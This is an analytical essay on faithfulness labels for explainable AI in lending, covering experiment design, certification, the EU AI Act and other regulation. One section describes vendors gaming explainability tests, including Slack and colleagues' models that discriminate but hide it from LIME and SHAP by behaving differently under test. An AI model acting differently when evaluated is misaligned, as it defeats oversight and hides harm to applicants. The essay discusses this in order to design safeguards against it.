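Research on notices that AI wrote a text has solved the main problem of study design by testing the notice on both true and false content. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* describes two experiments at the University of Zurich with nearly 2,000 participants. The notice made headlines less credible whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. The Debrief reports a study of social media posts about science, with more than 400 participants, in which the notice made false posts more credible and correct ones less so. The notice made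 the Zurich participants more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and it made participants in the other study worse at judging what was true. If the researchers had tested only true content, they would have seen trust fall in both studies and missed this difference.

An explainability label needs the same kind of test. The researchers could start with a loan model built by hand, so that they know the real main reason for every refusal. They would then prepare two explainers with similar-looking charts, one that names that reason in 90% of refusals and one that does so in 50%. Each participant would use one explainer and see a label rating its faithfulness at four squares, a label rating it at one square, or no label. The researchers would assign both the explainer and the label at random, so some people would see an accurate rating and others a false one.

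For each refusal, the participant either sends the applicant the main reason in the chart or pays for a check that always reveals the real one. Sending a real reason earns 10 pence, sending a false one costs 10 pence, and a check costs 5 pence. Sending reasons unchecked earns an average of 8 pence with the good explainer (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) and nothing with the poor one, while checking first always earns a net 5 pence. Participants therefore earn most by relying on the good explainer and checking the poor one, which gives the researchers an objective standard for appropriate reliance.

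The results might look like this, with fictional figures for the share of reasons that participants send unchecked:

| Label | Good explainer | Poor explainer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% |
| Four squares | 88% | 84% |
| One square | 45% | 35% |

With accurate grades, people would rely on the good explainer 88% of the time and the poor one 35%, a gap of 53 percentage points, compared with 10 when there is no label. With false grades, they would rely on the good explainer 45% of the time and the poor one 84%. The same label would be very useful or very harmful, depending entirely on whether its grades were right. An experiment like Pfeuffer's would show only that more squares lead to more trust.

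In the table, participants who saw no label noticed some of the poor explainer's mistakes and relied on it 10 points less than on the good one. Among those who saw four squares, the difference was only 4 points, which would suggest that a high grade makes people less watchful. To test this, the researchers could plant clues in some of the files, such as a chart that lists missed payments as a reason when the applicant has none, and compare how often people in each group send real and false reasons.

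Questionnaires would still help show what people trust. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) used separate questions about trust in an AI's predictions, its stated confidence and its overall capability. The loan experiment could do the same for the decisions, the chart and the label, which would show whether people wrongly take a high faithfulness grade to mean that the decisions are good.

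With about 100 people in each of the six groups, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between any two groups, if individual rates of reliance have a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting whether a label changes reliance by ten points more for one explainer than for the other would take about 200 people per group. Participants should be people who handle loan applications. In the first half of the files, as in their ordinary work, they should not learn whether the reasons they sent were real. Giving them that feedback in the second half would show how quickly they stop believing a false grade.

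## Who fills in, checks and requires labels

A false grade can do more harm than no grade, so it matters who vouches for the label. The vendor of System B, the 400 boosted trees with an added explainer, built the product, chose and ran the tests, and wrote the label. The label discloses this, but the lender still has to guess how much to trust the results.

### From test to publication

Suppose an outside scheme labelled B instead. The vendor would first freeze one version of B, its explainer and all the settings, and give a testing laboratory a way to run them. The laboratory must be able to change an application and record the new estimate and chart, because the faithfulness test replaces inputs one at a time. It wouldn't need to see the 400 trees. It would test B on loan applications that the vendor has never seen, recruit people to read the charts, and pass the results to the scheme's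 operator.

The operator turns the results into squares, using thresholds it has already published. It is safer for the operator to set these thresholds, because a laboratory could adjust them to please a regular client. The operator then publishes the label in a register, where the lender can check that the version on sale is the one the laboratory tested. The operator also needs the power to withdraw the label, and it needs a list of B's customers so it can notify them, since a loan officer who printed the label a year ago may not see that it has been removed from the register.

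System A, the scorecard, would need less work. The laboratory could run 50 applications to confirm that the lender's software follows the points table, and the only expensive step would be testing whether applicants can use the table. System C, the language model that writes its own reasons, is the hardest to label. Its vendor may rent the model from another company that can change it without notice, which leaves the vendor with no fixed version to submit.

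### Self-declaration, certification and registers

| | Self-declaration | Third-party certification | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low: the vendor already has the code and data | High: outside tests, fees and renewals | Low for each entry, but checking entries costs extra |
| Access to the system | Full | Whatever the vendor grants | None, unless the law adds a power to inspect |
| Incentive to flatter | Strong | Weaker, but real if the vendor chooses and pays the certifier | That of whoever files the entry, though rivals and journalists can read it |

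A register is a place to publish labels and can be combined with either of the other two. It makes false claims easier to find but does not check them.

Certification costs small vendors more per customer. If it cost €20,000 (a made-up figure), a vendor with 200 customers would pay €100 per customer, and one with four would pay €5,000.

Paying an outsider doesn't guarantee an honest result either. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, some factories instead got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Pollution is easier to measure than faithfulness, but an explainability scheme could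 copy the whole arrangement, with the scheme's operator collecting the fees and assigning the laboratories.

### What audits of privacy labels found

Apps provide the best evidence on self-declared labels. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare on a privacy label which data their apps collect, and Google later introduced a similar label for Android.

Simon Koch and colleagues checked Apple's privacy labels in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022). They put recognisable data on test phones, opened 1,687 apps from the German App Store without interacting with them, and recorded what the apps sent. At least 276 apps (16%) sent data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, because many apps collect more once someone uses them.

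In 2023, the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of the apps. This is less direct evidence of label errors, because a policy may cover all of a company's products, and a label can therefore disagree with it and still be right about the app. The two audits show that errors were common but do not establish a single error rate.

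Some of the errors were probably honest mistakes. Tianshi Li and colleagues interviewed 12 iPhone app developers in 2022 and found that developers misunderstood Apple's terms and did not always know what data other companies' code in their apps collected. B's vendor could make the same kind of mistake by using an explanation library without knowing its default settings.

False explainability labels would be harder to catch than false privacy labels. Anyone with a phone and the right software can watch what an app transmits, but an applicant who sees one bar chart explaining a decision cannot test whether it is accurate.

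### Raising a score without improving the explanation

A vendor can get a better score by testing often and publishing only the best result. B's lower faithfulness result is 71%, which earns two squares. Suppose the vendor tested the same explainer on 20 random sets of 100 applications. By chance alone, the best result would probably be around 79 or 80%, enough for a third square under the plain thresholds. With sets of 1,000 applications, picking the best result would add less than three points. The stricter rule, which requires a 90% chance that the true result clears the threshold, would also prevent B from getting the third square here.

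A vendor that knows which replacement values the laboratory uses can also tune an explainer to do well on those values without improving on others. For example, the vendor could instruct C to mention any note from a branch manager. C would then do well on the test with planted notes but might still never mention an applicant's age.

A third possibility is that a system behaves differently under test. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate to explain a model. As a result, the explanations often pointed to harmless inputs. A faithfulness test that relies on similarly artificial cases could miss the same deception.

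Hidden test cases are the main safeguard against tuning. They stop working if a vendor can submit a product repeatedly and learn from each score, so the operator should limit attempts and replace the cases every year. Fixed settings prevent the vendor from choosing the most flattering replacement value or comparison group. If the laboratory draws its cases from real loan files and changes them realistically, the test is also harder for a system to detect.

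Keeping test cases secret conflicts with the need for reproducible results. In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) examined the first draft of the EU's AI Act and concluded that any metric used for compliance has to be accessible and its results reproducible. A scheme can largely meet this requirement and still keep the current year's test cases secret by publishing its full protocol at the start and each year's cases after retiring them, with personal details removed. Outsiders could then repeat the previous year's tests.

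The operator spot-checks published labels by buying or borrowing the product as a customer would and repeating the test. Suppose a false square brings in €50,000 of extra sales, and the operator rechecks 5% of labels each year and catches every false one it rechecks. The fine would have to exceed €1 million to make cheating unprofitable. If the operator rechecked half of the labels, €100,000 would be enough. A scheme that can't impose large fines therefore has to check often, or concentrate on products that draw complaints.

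### When an update voids a label

B's label expires when the vendor changes the model, the explanation program or its settings. Applied literally, this rule would make the vendor repeat every test after every change, including the expensive one with applicants. A scheme could be more precise:

| Change | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| The vendor redesigns the chart | The comprehensibility result lapses until new readers have tried it |
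| The vendor retrains B on newer loans | Faithfulness and stability lapse until the laboratory reruns the tests; comprehensibility can stay if the charts look the same |
| The vendor changes the explainer, the comparison group or an input | The whole label lapses |
| Another company replaces the model inside C | The whole label lapses |
| The lender starts using B for student loans | The label stays valid for personal loans but does not cover the new use |
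| Nothing changes for a year | The laboratory repeats the automatic tests on recent applications |

The last rule is needed because applicants change even when the software stays the same. After a rise in unemployment, for example, the number of years in the current job might be a factor in many more refusals than when the laboratory tested the software.

Retraining need not leave B without a label, because the vendor can submit the new version before customers receive it.

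The operator needs another method to detect unannounced updates to C. It could store 200 invented applications with C's answers and rerun them every month. C's first stated reason was the same in 78% of repeat runs, so some answers will differ even if C has not changed. A fall to 70% would be unlikely to happen by chance, and the operator could suspend the label until the vendor explained it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

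Three articles of the AI Act cover what people must be told about a system, but none requires a label or a measured explanation. The dates below reflect the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that entered into force in July.

| Article | Applies from | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | The vendor gives the organisation using the system enough information to interpret its output |
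| 50 | 2 August 2026, with extra time for some older systems | Vendors and users of AI give notice of certain uses and mark generated content |
| 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper | The organisation using the system explains individual decisions on request |

Article 13 of the AI Act is the closest to an explainability label. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the Annex III uses whose deadline moved, so the article would cover the lender's systems. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must come with clear instructions for the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* identifies several clauses that explanation methods can help to meet, including those on information relevant to explaining the output. The instructions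 must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, but the article doesn't require them to state how faithful the explanations are. B's vendor could therefore comply by describing the bar chart without testing its faithfulness.

Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, observes that the Act leaves open when a system needs an intrinsically interpretable model or a post-hoc explainer. Schnurr argues that information about a system's abilities and limits will generally be enough, and that sector-specific guidance should identify the exceptions. This is a plausible reading of the text, but it would leave applicants dependent on guidance that has not yet been written. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project.

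Even after December 2027, no outsider would routinely check B. Biometric systems are the only Annex III use on the amendment's list of tasks for outside assessors, so a vendor of credit software assesses its own compliance. Products on the market before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Quarterly retraining can alter the charts, but it isn't clear whether it would count as a significant design change.

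Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The amendment did not postpone this article, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date stayed the same. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older products, read literally, could also cover lenders that use them. A refused applicant would therefore be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone in 2026.

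She may not need to, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Data protection law and the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive both entitle people to explanations of automated credit assessments. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 explanations should be more than a formality, disclosing the specific data used and enabling people to recognise a violation of their rights. Explanations must be faithful to the system for people to recognise a violation, since a chart that hid the role of age would also hide the discrimination.

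Article 50 matters mainly for C. According to the European Commission, the article's duties include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and adding machine-readable marks to generated content. Vendors whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks.

The Act also sets up a public database of high-risk systems, but the amendment reduced what some entries contain. A vendor whose system has a use listed in Annex III must still register it, even if the vendor considers it exempt from the high-risk rules. The vendor no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons, but authorities can request the full assessment.

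### Records in Britain and source attributes in America

The British government keeps a register of its own algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies publish a short, plain description of each tool and a longer technical record of its purpose, data, human oversight and risks. In February 2024, the government made this mandatory for central departments through policy rather than an act of Parliament. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, which suggests that a duty to publish achieves little without enforcement. The standard doesn't include a score for explanations or cover private lenders.

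American rules for clinical software require more detail. A 2023 rule from the US health department set out 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools in certified health-record software, with a compliance date of 1 January 2025. They include the tool's intended use, inputs, known risks and measures of performance. Clinicians must be able to look them up in the software. The list resembles a model card and has no field for how faithful an explanation is.

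In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation, so a software buyer should check the final rule before relying on them. When a label depends on one regulation, vendors may stop filling it in if the government drops that regulation.

### What the standards define

Two international standards from 2025 cover the vocabulary and methods a label would need. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that different people may need about an AI system, which would help a scheme decide which facts to disclose. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes the aims of explainability and methods for achieving them at different stages of a system's life. Neither sets scores or pass marks, and neither has levels like those of IEEE 7001.

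According to Sovrano and colleagues, the 2020 ISO/IEC report TR 24028 called for measuring the quality of explanations and named continuity, consistency and selectivity as key measurements. Continuity and consistency concern the stability of explanations, not their faithfulness.

European standards bodies are preparing their own standards for the AI Act. A vendor that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so these standards could have more practical effect than the international ones. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers how to meet legal duties on logging, transparency and human oversight, such as those in Article 13. These duties do not include grading explanations. The standards are late, and the European Union gives this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

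### Dozens of trust labels

Many organisations have proposed labels for AI in general. *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023, reissued 2025), by the EU-funded project Adra-e, lists 39 schemes. Fifteen of these are codes of conduct or ethics, which generally have no measurable criteria or audit. Adra-e examined 11 labels and certificates more closely. It meant to select schemes already in use, but by its own account only three were operational, three were in progress and five were still proposals.

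| Who assesses the product? | Schemes |
|---|---|
| The vendor | 4 |
| An outsider | 4 |
| Either or both | 2 |
| No information | 1 |

Only one of the 11 had a yearly reassessment, and another promised "regular" ones. The rest reassessed products when needed or as required, so a label could remain in use after the version it describes has been replaced. Adra-e found no clear structure for auditing the products that carried the labels.

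Four of the 11 had criteria that the review linked to explainability, such as documenting the system, telling people about automated decisions, and giving them a way to appeal. These criteria are useful, but B could meet all of them even if its bar chart were wrong half the time. The count may be slightly low, because the review did not include the VDE label among the four, although VDE SPEC 90012 grades explainability. The review dates from 2023, so some schemes will have started or disappeared since.

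### Compulsory, voluntary or sector by sector

The best argument for a compulsory label is that vendors with poor results won't volunteer them, especially if buyers treat an unlabelled product as average, as they did in the traffic-light experiment. Loan applicants also can't protect themselves by choosing a better-labelled product, because the lender chooses the software. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a mandatory label for riskier algorithmic systems in 2019, but it would disclose only whether and how far an organisation uses such systems.

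But a law would have to specify a test, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Vendors would optimise for the test the law named, and changing the law could take years. The cost would fall hardest on small vendors, including the vendor of System A, which needs the label least. According to Adra-e, fourteen EU member states also preferred a lighter approach, with more self-certification to encourage innovation. The privacy-label audits are a good reason to doubt that unchecked self-certification would be accurate.

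Limiting the label to one sector removes part of the difficulty. Schnurr recommends common metrics, test data and procedures for particular areas because the Act covers too many kinds of system for one set of rules. Lending suits this approach well because applications contain similar facts and lead to similar decisions, which lenders already have to explain. A regulator could require one test for both B and C, such as how often correcting the main stated reason reverses a refusal. The lender could then compare their squares.

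Lending regulators could also introduce the label in stages, first requiring only basic facts: whether a person can follow the model, where the explanations come from, and who tested them. Grades could stay voluntary until several laboratories had tested the same products and got similar results. A vendor that had run no tests could comply in an afternoon by entering "not tested". The lender would then know that the vendor had not tested the explanations, which none of the rules above requires the vendor to disclose.
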